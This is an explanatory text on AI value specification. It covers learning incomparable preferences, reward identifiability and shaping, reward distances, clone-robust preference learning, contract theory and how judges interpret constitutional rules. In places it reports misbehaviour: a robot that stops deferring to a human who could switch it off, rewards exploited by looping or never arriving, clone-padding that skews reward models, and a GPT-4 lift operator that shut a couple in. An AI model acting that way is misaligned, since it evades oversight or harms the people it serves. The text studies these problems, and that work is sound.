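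A person who looks irrational to an AI system can lose control over it. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a robot can take a proposed action, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. If the human is rational, deferring is never worse than acting or doing nothing. If she makes errors and the robot is certain of her utility function, deferring is never the best choice. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of her utility never deferred. The simulated humans had one utility function and made random errors, so the simulations didn't test incomparability directly. But a robot that mistakes forced reversals for random errors would have the same reason to bypass its designer.

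An experiment could instead let people decline to choose. *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. According to Drago and colleagues, those who could defer chose more consistently. This might have happened even if everyone had complete preferences, because people who can skip the hardest pairs also avoid many of their random errors. Stronger evidence of incompleteness is that a model with incomplete preferences explained the choices and deferrals together better than the standard theory of rational choice did.

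Deferral still doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. Drago and colleagues cite Tversky and Shafir (1992), who found experimentally that people deferred more often when the options conflicted, and Dhar (1997), who found the same when the options were similarly attractive. A "no preference" button would therefore collect both kinds of answer. Engineers commonly discard such answers or count them as half a vote for each option. Discarding them loses evidence of conflict, and splitting the vote records a tie, which leads to the result already seen for A, A+ and B.

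### Learning from four labels

Drago and colleagues propose collecting four labels instead of two. For any pair of behaviours, a person can answer that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equal, or that they are incomparable. The learner assumes that she judges each behaviour by a list of utilities, one per objective. For d objectives, let δ₁ to δ_d be the first behaviour's lead on each, with a negative number where it is behind. The model then gives each label a score:

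- first better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × s + β

The spread of the leads, s, is √d times their standard deviation, which for two objectives equals |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2. The conflict sensitivity γ sets how much this spread counts. The numbers α and β reflect how readily the person answers "equal" or "incomparable" in general. The probability of a label is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four labels' scores.

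Route A+ is seven minutes faster than B and crushes four more plants. If each minute and each plant counts as one unit, the difference is (7, −4). With γ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0, the scores are 1.5 for "first better", −1.5 for "second better", 1 for "equal" and about 7.78 (11/√2) for "incomparable". Raising e to these scores gives about 4.5, 0.2, 2.7 and 2,388, so the probability of "incomparable" is 2,388/2,395, or about 0.997.

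That looks right for this pair, but a sensitivity of 1 is too high. The table compares it with 0.5, with α and β unchanged.

| Difference (time, plants) | γ | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, −4): A+ against B | 1 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| (7, −4): A+ against B | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.868 |
| (7, 0): seven minutes faster, same damage | 1 | 0.187 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.797 |
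| (7, 0): seven minutes faster, same damage | 0.5 | 0.694 | 0.001 | 0.057 | 0.249 |
| (0, 0): B against C | either | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 |

At γ = 1, the model predicts that the designer will usually call two routes incomparable when one is seven minutes faster and does the same damage, even though she has said outright that the faster one is better. This happens because s grows whenever the leads differ in size, even if none is negative. Drago and colleagues show that, for two objectives, γ must be below 1/√2 (about 0.71) to guarantee that "incomparable" is never more likely than a clear preference when one option dominates. For three objectives, γ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61 to meet both this condition and their basic requirements. For four or more, no value of γ meets all of these conditions.

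The model also retains an exchange rate between values. The odds of "first better" against "second better" depend only on the sum of the leads. For A+ against B that sum is 3, so in the rare cases where the designer states a preference, the odds favour A+ by e³, or about 20 to 1. If she has no exchange rate, the sum comes from the model's form and the few pairs she was willing to rank. An engineer who then trained the robot to maximise the sum would again be using a complete ranking.

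### Why the four-label model is hard to fit

The learner fits the model by minimising a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the labels that people gave. A program can follow a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss downhill to the best fit. But Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no reasonable four-label model has a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every label. Here, a reasonable model is one whose most likely label is "first better" when the first option is far ahead on every objective, "second better" when it is far behind on every objective, "equal" when there is no difference, and "incomparable" when the conflict between objectives is extreme.

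The proof supposes that such a model exists. It follows a straight line from an extreme conflict in one direction, through zero difference, to an extreme conflict in the other:

1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the likeliest of four labels, so its probability is above 1/4 and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability p all along the line.
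2. In the middle, "equal" must be likelier than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2.
3. The probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would prevent it from being higher in the middle than at that end. But it must be below p at the end and above p in the middle.
4. The other two labels therefore share 1 − p at each end. Each must stay below p, so each is above 1 − 2p, which is more than zero. Their losses also level off at both ends, so their probabilities are constant too.
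5. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Equal" then has probability zero everywhere, including in the middle, where it is supposed to be the likeliest label.

As a result, training may stop at a fit that no small change improves but that isn't the best one. Drago and colleagues give an upper bound on the error of such a fit. One part of the bound shrinks as data accumulate, but another part, proportional to the share of "incomparable" labels, doesn't. The actual error may be smaller than the bound. For two objectives, they can find the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three open.

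Even a perfect fit to the labels doesn't fully determine the objectives. With two objectives, the labels leave open only which is which and how large the conflict between them is. The size of the conflict is undetermined because doubling it has the same effect as doubling γ. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same labels. The labels always determine the sum of the objectives. Drago and colleagues suspect that four labels carry too little information to recover many objectives.

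These results rest on strong assumptions. The engineer must know the number of objectives in advance, and utilities must be weighted sums of known features. If the robot's features leave out noise, the difference between B and C will be zero and the predicted label will be "equal", as in the last row of the table. The comparisons must also vary enough, with at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences for k features.

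The only experiment used a simulated expert whose answers came from the model itself. The behaviours were 20-step walks on a 5-by-5 grid, and each of ten runs used 5,000 labelled pairs. The researchers set γ to its true value of 0.5. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the learner recovered both well. When they added a third, avoiding obstacles, the learner attributed part of the obstacle penalty to the other two, as the theory predicts. The experiment confirms the mathematics but gives no evidence that people use the four labels as the model assumes.

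Wang doubts that respondents could tell incomparability apart from indifference and uncertainty. Doing so takes conceptual training, and a small panel of trained experts wouldn't represent the public. Drago and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that people may also call options incomparable because the request was ambiguous or the information incomplete, but their model covers only incomparability caused by conflict between objectives.

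The small-improvement test may be a more practical way to collect the same information. A respondent compares A with B, and later A+ with B. She needs no special vocabulary, and the software can infer from her answers that she doesn't regard A and B as equal. The test requires more questions, and an improvement that everyone recognises as one. To check whether she lacks information, the researchers could tell her more about the routes and ask again. If she then has a preference, she was probably missing information before. If she still has none, she may be unsure how much a plant matters, or she may find the routes incomparable.

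## Deciding which objectives and alternatives can be treated as the same

The designer doesn't need to settle every choice that a specification leaves open. It doesn't matter which of two reward functions the programmer installs if both lead the robot to the same decisions, or which of two routes it takes if they differ only in ways nobody cares about. Treating options as the same means asking the designer fewer questions, but it risks a value collapse, so an equivalence rule needs a justification. For reward functions, that justification can often be mathematical.

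### Harmless changes to a reward function

The simplest harmless change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. If the robot loses 60 points per minute instead of one, and 60w points per plant instead of w, every total becomes 60 times as large and the ranking of the routes stays the same.

Adding a constant is less safe. Adding 5 to the utility of each whole route doesn't change the ranking of the routes, but a programmer may instead add a constant to the reward for each step, which is then counted more times on longer routes. The table shows the robot's totals, with w = 1, when it receives one or two extra points for every minute on the road.

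| Route | Original utility | One extra point per minute | Two extra points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −14 | −4 | 6 |
| A+ | −13 | −4 | 5 |
| B | −16 | 0 | 16 |
| C | −16 | 0 | 16 |

With one extra point, time no longer affects the score, so A and A+ tie. This is a value collapse, because the designer said that A+ is better. With two extra points, slower routes score higher, and the robot would score best by never arriving.

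Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how courses of action rank if they all take the same number of steps. The ranking also stays the same if they all go on forever and the system discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an extra point per step adds exactly 10 to the total for every endless course of action.

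Engineers also add rewards to speed up learning. A robot that earns points only at the door may take a long time to find it, so they might pay it for each metre it gets closer. But if moving away costs nothing, the robot can earn more by driving back and forth than by delivering the parcel. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a method, potential shaping, that avoids this. The engineer gives each state s (each situation the system can be in) a number Φ(s), its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

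γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting (γ = 1), these extras sum to zero around any loop, so driving in circles earns no extra reward. Course slides from Brown University (2024) use this as the intuition for the general rule.

The rule also works with a discount. Suppose the robot takes two steps and stops, earning 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The start, middle and end states have potentials of 2, 5 and 0.

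1. Before shaping, the return (the discounted total) is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.
2. Shaping adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 to the first reward, which becomes 2.5.
3. It adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 to the second reward, which becomes 5.
4. The return is now 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.

The return has fallen by 2, which is the potential of the start. The middle potential cancels, because the first step adds 0.9 × 5 and the second step, after discounting, subtracts 0.9 × 5. On a path of n steps, every potential between the start and the end cancels in the same way:

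new return = old return − Φ(start) + γⁿ × Φ(end)

The last term is zero if the path ends in a state with potential zero, and it shrinks to zero if the path never ends. All paths from the same start therefore lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

The end states need a potential of zero. If this path ended in a state with potential 3, it would gain a bonus of 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 over a path that ended at 0. Adding a constant k to every step can fail for the same reason, since it amounts to giving every state, including the end states, a potential of −k/(1 − γ).

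Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the rewards other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can alter the best behaviour in some environment. An engineer who wants to treat more reward functions as equivalent therefore has to know something about where the system will operate.

### Equivalence depends on the use

The robot's best route is A+ whether w is 1 or 1.6, so the two formulas are equivalent for choosing among the four routes. If roadworks close A+, they are no longer equivalent, because the best route is A when w is 1 and B or C when w is 1.6.

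In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a general test. Data are sufficient for computing a result from a learned reward if any two reward functions that would produce the same data, were each the true one, also produce the same result. If even unlimited data are consistent with several reward functions, the reward is only partially identifiable.

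Their classification covers the main kinds of data. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The full policy of an expert who takes every optimal action and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potential shaping; redistribution between outcomes (explained below) |
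| Exact totals for complete runs | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with errors | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Comparisons of fragments of runs, with errors | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons of fragments of runs, without errors | At least the scale and the rewards for impossible steps, and more in some environments |
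| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start; the scale; rewards for unreachable steps |

Most of these data are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where they were collected. The exception is error-free comparisons. Suppose the designer always ranks three deliveries correctly as best, middling and worst. Her answers don't show whether a guaranteed middling delivery is better than an even chance of the best or the worst, and a robot facing random outcomes needs this information.

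Comparisons with errors determine more about the objective than comparisons without them, because Skalse and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is larger. Under that assumption, the error rate measures the size of the difference. A designer who picks at random between incomparable routes doesn't fit this pattern. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to fit such models perfectly, and that their results concern unlimited data.

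### When the odds change

Redistributing reward between outcomes seems harmless until the system moves to a new environment. Suppose a robot knocks on a door, and somebody answers half the time. One reward function gives 10 if somebody answers and 0 if nobody does. Another gives 5 for knocking, whether or not anybody answers. Both give 5 on average, so the robot would behave identically under either.

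Now the company moves the robot to a street where somebody answers 90% of the time. Knocking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first reward function and still a flat 5 under the second. Suppose leaving the parcel with a neighbour is always worth 7. That was better than knocking under both reward functions on the old street, but on the new street it is better only under the second.

The error can be of any size. At even odds, a reward of x for an answer and 10 − x for silence is also worth 5 on average. On the new street it is worth

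0.9x + 0.1 × (10 − x) = 0.8x + 1

An x of −126.25 makes knocking worth −100 there, although the robot's choices on the old street would have been the same under this reward as under the flat 5. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the odds differ between two environments, a reward function equivalent to the true one in the first can have any average value in the second. A learner that can't detect redistribution therefore has no guarantee that its reward will carry over.

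Better data can close this gap. If people compare fragments directly, including one in which somebody answers and one in which nobody does, the flat reward no longer fits. Data from both streets would also help. Another option is to let rewards depend only on the state and the action. This leaves no reward to redistribute across outcomes, but the programmer then can't assign a separate reward to each outcome of a step.

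Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies the reverse problem of when two sets of odds can count as the same. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, many different sets of odds lead to the same best actions under every possible reward. If rewards can also depend on the outcome, there is almost always some reward for which two different sets of odds lead to different best actions, provided that the system has at least one real choice and every outcome has some chance of occurring. In the streets example, changing the odds of an answer changes the expected value of a reward for getting an answer but not of a reward for knocking.

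### How much the remaining ambiguity costs

The test that Skalse and colleagues propose gives only a yes or a no. Two reward functions that fail it might lead to nearly equal results or to disastrously different ones. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the difference, in four steps:

1. Turn each piece of feedback into a constraint, and keep every reward function that satisfies all of them. They call this collection the feasible set. Its members are the admissible objectives.
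2. For each possible decision and each reward function in the set, calculate the loss from that decision if that reward function is the true one.
3. Find the largest loss that each decision could cause.
4. Take the decision whose largest loss is smallest. That loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for this use.

Suppose the robot's designer says only that a plant is worth between 1 and 3 minutes. If the robot takes A+ and w is 3, it scores −21 when B would have scored −16, a loss of 5. If it takes B and w is 1, it scores −16 when A+ would have scored −13, a loss of 3. A robot that must choose one route should therefore take B (or C, which ties with it), and the uninformativeness is 3 minutes. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the truth. Such a method might set w to 1 and take A+, without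 warning that this could lose 5 minutes.

Rescaling a formula was harmless before, but it can change the choice here. Measuring utility in plants instead of minutes divides each formula by its own w, which doesn't affect the order of routes under any single formula. But the largest loss from A+ becomes 5/3, or about 1.7 plants, and the largest loss from B becomes 3 plants, so the robust choice switches to A+. Formulas that differ only in scale are therefore interchangeable when the robot uses one of them, but not when it compares losses across several. Lazzati and Metelli limit all rewards to between 0 and 1, which puts a common ceiling on losses, but this is also a decision about how to compare objectives.

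They also point out that when the aim is to output a single reward function, the robust answer can lie outside the feasible set, meaning that a compromise between admissible objectives may contradict something the designer said. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one use, estimating how much better one policy is than another. They tested it only in a small illustrative experiment.

Comparing policies may not require the full reward function. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its value. If a driver takes A+ 75% of the time and B 25%, A+ is worth ln 3, or about 1.1 units, more than B. The values themselves remain unknown, since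 adding 100 to both would produce the same choices. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this extends to decisions with many steps, where an analyst can compare policies using the logarithm of the choice probabilities in place of the reward.

To get a unique reward function, the analyst has to add a convention, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing. The convention doesn't affect how policies compare while the odds stay the same, but it can when they change, for the same reason that redistribution caused problems on the new street.

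In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that with n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. However, their measure counts an error less when the demonstrations provide less information about that combination of weights. If noise and plant damage always occur together, for example, dividing the penalty wrongly between them doesn't count as an error. The guarantee is useful for imitating the expert in the same setting, but it doesn't ensure that the learned reward is accurate for a quiet route that damages plants.

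### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Researchers who test a reward-learning method on a known reward function need to measure how close the learned reward is to the known one. Subtracting one from the other is misleading. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values a lot without changing any decision, and a reward with tiny values differs little from its negative even though the two lead to opposite behaviour.

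The solution is a pseudometric, which is a distance that can be zero between two different things. *EPIC*, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) and has two stages. The first adds a correction to the reward R for each step from s to s′ by action a:

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. The correction removes any potential shaping added to R, so all shaped versions of a reward become identical. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation does not depend on scale or added constants, so the result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

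EPIC draws states at random, so it includes steps that can't happen, such as a jump from the garden straight to the depot. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this as a source of inaccurate values, because a learned reward function has had no training on those steps. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which draws the next states in its correction according to their actual probabilities in the environment.

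Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore redistribution between outcomes. They proceed in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with a standard form that is the same for all versions that differ only by potential shaping or redistribution.
2. Divide the standard form by its size, unless it is zero throughout. This removes the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

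For a single choice among A, A+ and B, one of their standard forms amounts to subtracting the three routes' average utility from each route's utility. With w = 1, this changes the utilities from −14, −13 and −16 to 0.33, 1.33 and −1.67. Dividing these by the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.16, gives 0.15, 0.62 and −0.77. The straight-line distance between two lists of utilities scaled this way can range from 0 to 2.

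| Formulas | Best route | Order of the three routes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 and w = 1.4 | same | same | 0.43 |
| w = 1 and w = 1.6 | same | different | 1.06 |
| w = 1 and w = 2 | different | different | 1.82 |

The formulas with w = 1 and w = 1.4 rank the three routes identically, but the STARC distance between them isn't zero. That distance is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies alike, including those that choose at random. Tossing a coin between A+ and B yields −14.5 on average when w is 1, which is worse than taking A. When w is 1.4, it yields −15.3, which is better than A's −15.6. Requiring zero distance is therefore stricter than requiring agreement on the best route, and a designer who needs only the best route may reject a good formula by requiring it.

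A small STARC distance between two reward functions guarantees that optimising one loses little of the other's reward, and a large distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is large. Skalse and colleagues show that any other distance with both guarantees must agree with theirs up to constant factors. Their proofs assume finitely many states and actions, a fixed discount and known probabilities for the outcomes of every action.

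EPIC doesn't require the odds, which helps when nobody knows where the system will operate. But its original guarantee covers only optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither of STARC's bounds. STARC's guarantees, however, apply to one environment at a time. On the street where half the doors open, the STARC distance between the flat 5 and the outcome-based reward is zero. Someone who plans to use the reward on the new street has to recalculate the distance with the new odds.

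### Merging alternatives with the same features

The usual rule treats two alternatives as the same if they match on a list of features. Routes B and C both take 16 minutes and crush no plants, so the robot's software would store them as one route. This is safe for every utility function that uses only those two features, but not if the designer also cares about noise.

Merging at this stage is worse than a tie in the formula. If the software keeps separate records for B and C, a programmer can break the tie later by adding a noise term. A single record labelled "16 minutes, no plants" loses the information that distinguishes them, so the software can't show the designer the pair and ask about it.

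Merging near-duplicates is also risky, because two options can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose the software treats any two routes as equal if their times differ by a minute or less. If the city has routes of every length from 9 to 16 minutes, it will merge 9 with 10, 10 with 11 and so on. Since routes equal to the same route must equal each other, a 9-minute route will then count as equal to a 16-minute one. It is therefore safer to keep near-duplicates separate and adjust how much each one counts.

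### Near-copies in preference data

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, apply this approach to the comparisons that reward models learn from. Language models write many of the answers that people compare, and these answers may be close copies of one another. The paper examines whether adding a copy, which provides almost no new information about what people want, changes the learned reward.

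It does with the standard method, which finds the rewards that best predict people's choices, with a small penalty for large values. Procaccia and colleagues use the fact that these rewards rank answers by their average win rates, where an answer's win rate against another is the share of comparisons it wins. Their example has three answers, a, b and c, and three groups of people who rank them differently. The table shows how often the answer in each row beats the one in each column, with 0.50 for an answer against itself.

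| Answer | against a | against b | against c | Total | Total after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Answer a is ahead at first. Then somebody adds an exact copy of c, so each answer's result against c counts twice. Because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it, the copy helps b more than a, and b takes the lead even though nobody's preferences have changed. A company that wanted b to win could do this by submitting more versions of c.

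The remedy is to give each answer a weight and to count each comparison in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. If a, b and c each have a weight of one third, adding an exact copy of c splits c's third between the two. The weighted averages remain 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, so a stays ahead.

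The correction is approximate for copies that aren't exact. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square, where three corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a point close to one of the heavier corners, that corner's weight falls to 0.025 and the new point gets about 0.395. Their combined weight is therefore about 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the corner alone. This discrepancy shrinks as the copy gets closer, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance, a sufficiently close copy will change the learned rewards by less than that tolerance.

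The proof assumes that the difference in how much a person values two answers is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Answers at distance zero must therefore have equal value. If the distance between routes depends only on time and plants, B and C are treated as identical, and a designer who wants quiet violates the assumption. For text, Procaccia and colleagues suggest measuring distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to passages. Replacing an adjective with a synonym should barely change a passage's embedding, but inserting "not" may also change it little, even though it can reverse the meaning.

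The researchers also ran a small experiment with the request "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. The experiment shows that near-copies can change which topic scores highest in realistic text. However, the researchers designed the data to contain distinct groups of answers, and they draw no conclusion about how common the problem is. Each answer also appeared in only one comparison, while the theory assumes many comparisons for every pair.

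Ignoring the number of copies isn't always right, either. The weighted method approximates what the standard one would learn if the data covered the whole space of possible answers evenly. This removes a distortion if a dataset contains many similar answers because somebody duplicated them, but if users really do encounter such answers more often, it reduces the influence of the most common cases. Somebody also has to define the space of possible answers. Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in the experiment and obtained similar results with other shapes. In the published version, they mention independent work by Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) that uses different weights for the same purpose.

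### A criterion for merging

A usable rule is to merge two alternatives only if no admissible objective separates them in any setting where the result will be used. Two objectives can be merged only if they give the same result in every such setting. The objectives with w = 1 and w = 1.6 can't be merged because they disagree on the best route in at least one of the two settings, A+ open and A+ closed.

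Some of these equivalences can be checked exactly. If utility is a weighted sum of listed features, the difference in utility between two alternatives is also a weighted sum. Linear programming can find the largest and smallest difference over all the weights that the designer's statements allow. If both are zero, the alternatives have equal utility under every allowed set of weights. For two reward functions in a small environment with known transition probabilities, a STARC distance of zero shows that they rank all policies the same way. An engineer can repeat this calculation for each environment on a list. If the system might operate in any environment, two reward functions can safely be treated as the same only if they differ by no more than positive rescaling and potential shaping.

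With large learned models, researchers can rarely check exactly whether two items can be treated as the same. They can instead search for an admissible objective that separates the items, for example by training models to disagree. Finding one is a good reason not to merge the items but, as with DivDis, failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

No calculation can show that the list of features is complete. Taken literally, the criterion would forbid almost every merger. For example, the designer has never said that the colour of the gate on route B is irrelevant, so an objective that rewards green gates is consistent with everything she has said. To merge anything, somebody has to judge that certain differences don't matter, and the designer can confirm that judgement. She might say that gates are irrelevant but be unsure about noise. The software can then merge routes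 that differ only in their gates, and keep B and C apart until she decides.

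## Interpreting written instructions or asking what was meant

The robot may have to make its next delivery before the designer has decided about noise. It may be able to choose a route by interpreting what she has already said in light of what people usually expect of a delivery. If not, it can ask her, but this takes up her time and helps only if she has an answer.

### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that such contracts are usually impossible to write. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas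 that arrive rotten.

Contracts have gaps for reasons other than a lack of foresight, and most of these also apply to reward functions:

- Working out and writing down every term takes more effort than it is worth.
- Some things are too hard to describe or check. In the same way, engineers don't know how to write a reward for making room for other drivers.
- The parties expect to know more later, so they plan to renegotiate or leave the gap to a court. A designer may similarly plan to revise the reward.

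Contracts work even when they are incomplete, because courts and customs supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that knocks over a vase while moving boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. She would expect to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed if she broke it. She would also know that the implied terms have limits. For example, she doesn't have to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

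Under Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal, a robot would have to predict how the community would judge an action in its context, rather than follow a list of customs, and count any predicted disapproval against the action. It may be right to knock over the vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and wrong again if the patients consider the vase sacred. This is a research programme, and the paper doesn't describe a working system.

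Custom would help the delivery robot with some open choices. Most people expect night deliveries to be quiet, so an implied term would put route B above route C. Custom would be less useful for choosing between A+ and B. Neighbours might disapprove of a robot that crushes four plants to save seven minutes, but no custom sets how many minutes a plant is worth. Custom also reflects what people generally want, and this designer may care less about noise because she knows the house is empty. She can override an implied term by stating her wishes, as the parties to a contract often can.

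If nobody can fill a gap, it may help to reward the measurable goals less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this idea from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued that paying teachers by test results draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Likewise, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if the reward for cooperating with other drivers is unreliable.

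### Narrowing the readings of a rule

Legal systems have ways to limit how differently judges read the same text. Higher laws prevail over lower ones, earlier rulings bind later courts, and judges follow canons of construction, which are conventions for reading statutes. Courts can also strike down a rule that is too vague to guide anyone. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who govern AI systems with written principles have few comparable safeguards.

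In one example of the problem, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. After learning of a lockdown against a deadly virus, the model shut the doors on a couple who wanted to go to the lobby. It later applied the same law differently and released them, because it judged that keeping them there would do more harm.

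Such readings can influence training. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a principle drawn at random, and a model later judges which of two answers follows a principle better. Developers then train a model on these judgements, so it also learns the judge's reading of each principle.

He and colleagues measure disagreement by asking several judges whether an answer complies with a rule and computing the entropy of their verdicts:

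entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Here p is the share of judges who find that the answer complies and q is the share who don't. Entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

The researchers turned Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 56 rules and gave them, along with real conversations between users and a chatbot, to five openly available language models acting as judges. For 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%. A single dissenting judge counted as disagreement. If each judge departed from a shared answer at random one time in ten, the five would still disagree about 41% of the time, so part of the disagreement may be noise.

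One remedy is to keep the rule unchanged and give all the judges the same instruction for interpreting it. He and colleagues wrote twelve such instructions, based on legal theories and canons, and tested them in 5,000 conversations on the five rules that had divided the judges most. The judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction, but some instructions barely reduced disagreement on some rules. One instruction applied the omitted-case canon, under which a judge treats whatever the text doesn't cover as not covered. The judges' uninstructed verdicts tended to differ most from restrictive readings like this one, so these models tended to extend a rule to cases it doesn't mention.

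The other remedy is to rewrite the rule:

1. Have one model judge conversations under each of the twelve instructions, as if it were twelve judges, and find the conversations that divide them most.
2. Show a second model three of these conversations and have it write ten new versions of the rule.
3. Keep the version with the lowest average entropy on a separate set of hard conversations.
4. Repeat for up to ten rounds, or until the improvement falls below 0.01.

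He and colleagues also trained a rewriting model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for changing too many characters. The table shows the best revisions of five rules and their average entropy on 5,000 conversations not used for rewriting.

| Subject of the rule | An answer originally had to | A revised rule requires it to | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery, cruelty | discourage and oppose them | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
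| Privacy, property and similar rights | respect them | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression, religion | respect it | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | minimise them | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | minimise them | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven human reviewers found that these revisions didn't substantially change the meaning. But the first revision turns a duty to oppose cruelty into a duty not to support it. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about pasta. A strict judge could say that the answer breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, while a lenient judge could say that the rule doesn't apply. Both would accept the answer under the revised rule. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the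 rule easier to satisfy, since a rule that every answer satisfies would have an entropy of zero.

### What model specifications leave open

AI companies also publish longer documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for gaps in these documents by creating requests in which two values conflict. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models wrote a request for each pair, plus two more versions in which the user leans towards one value or the other. In one request, the user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will certainly halve IT costs, so following the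 user's instructions conflicts with the good of the business.

After removing refusals and incomplete results, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, each answered by twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model rated every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for each value and used the larger one as the disagreement score. A score of 1.5 counts as high and occurs, for example, when half the models strongly favour a value and the other half are neutral.

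In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. These figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the requests to provoke conflict.

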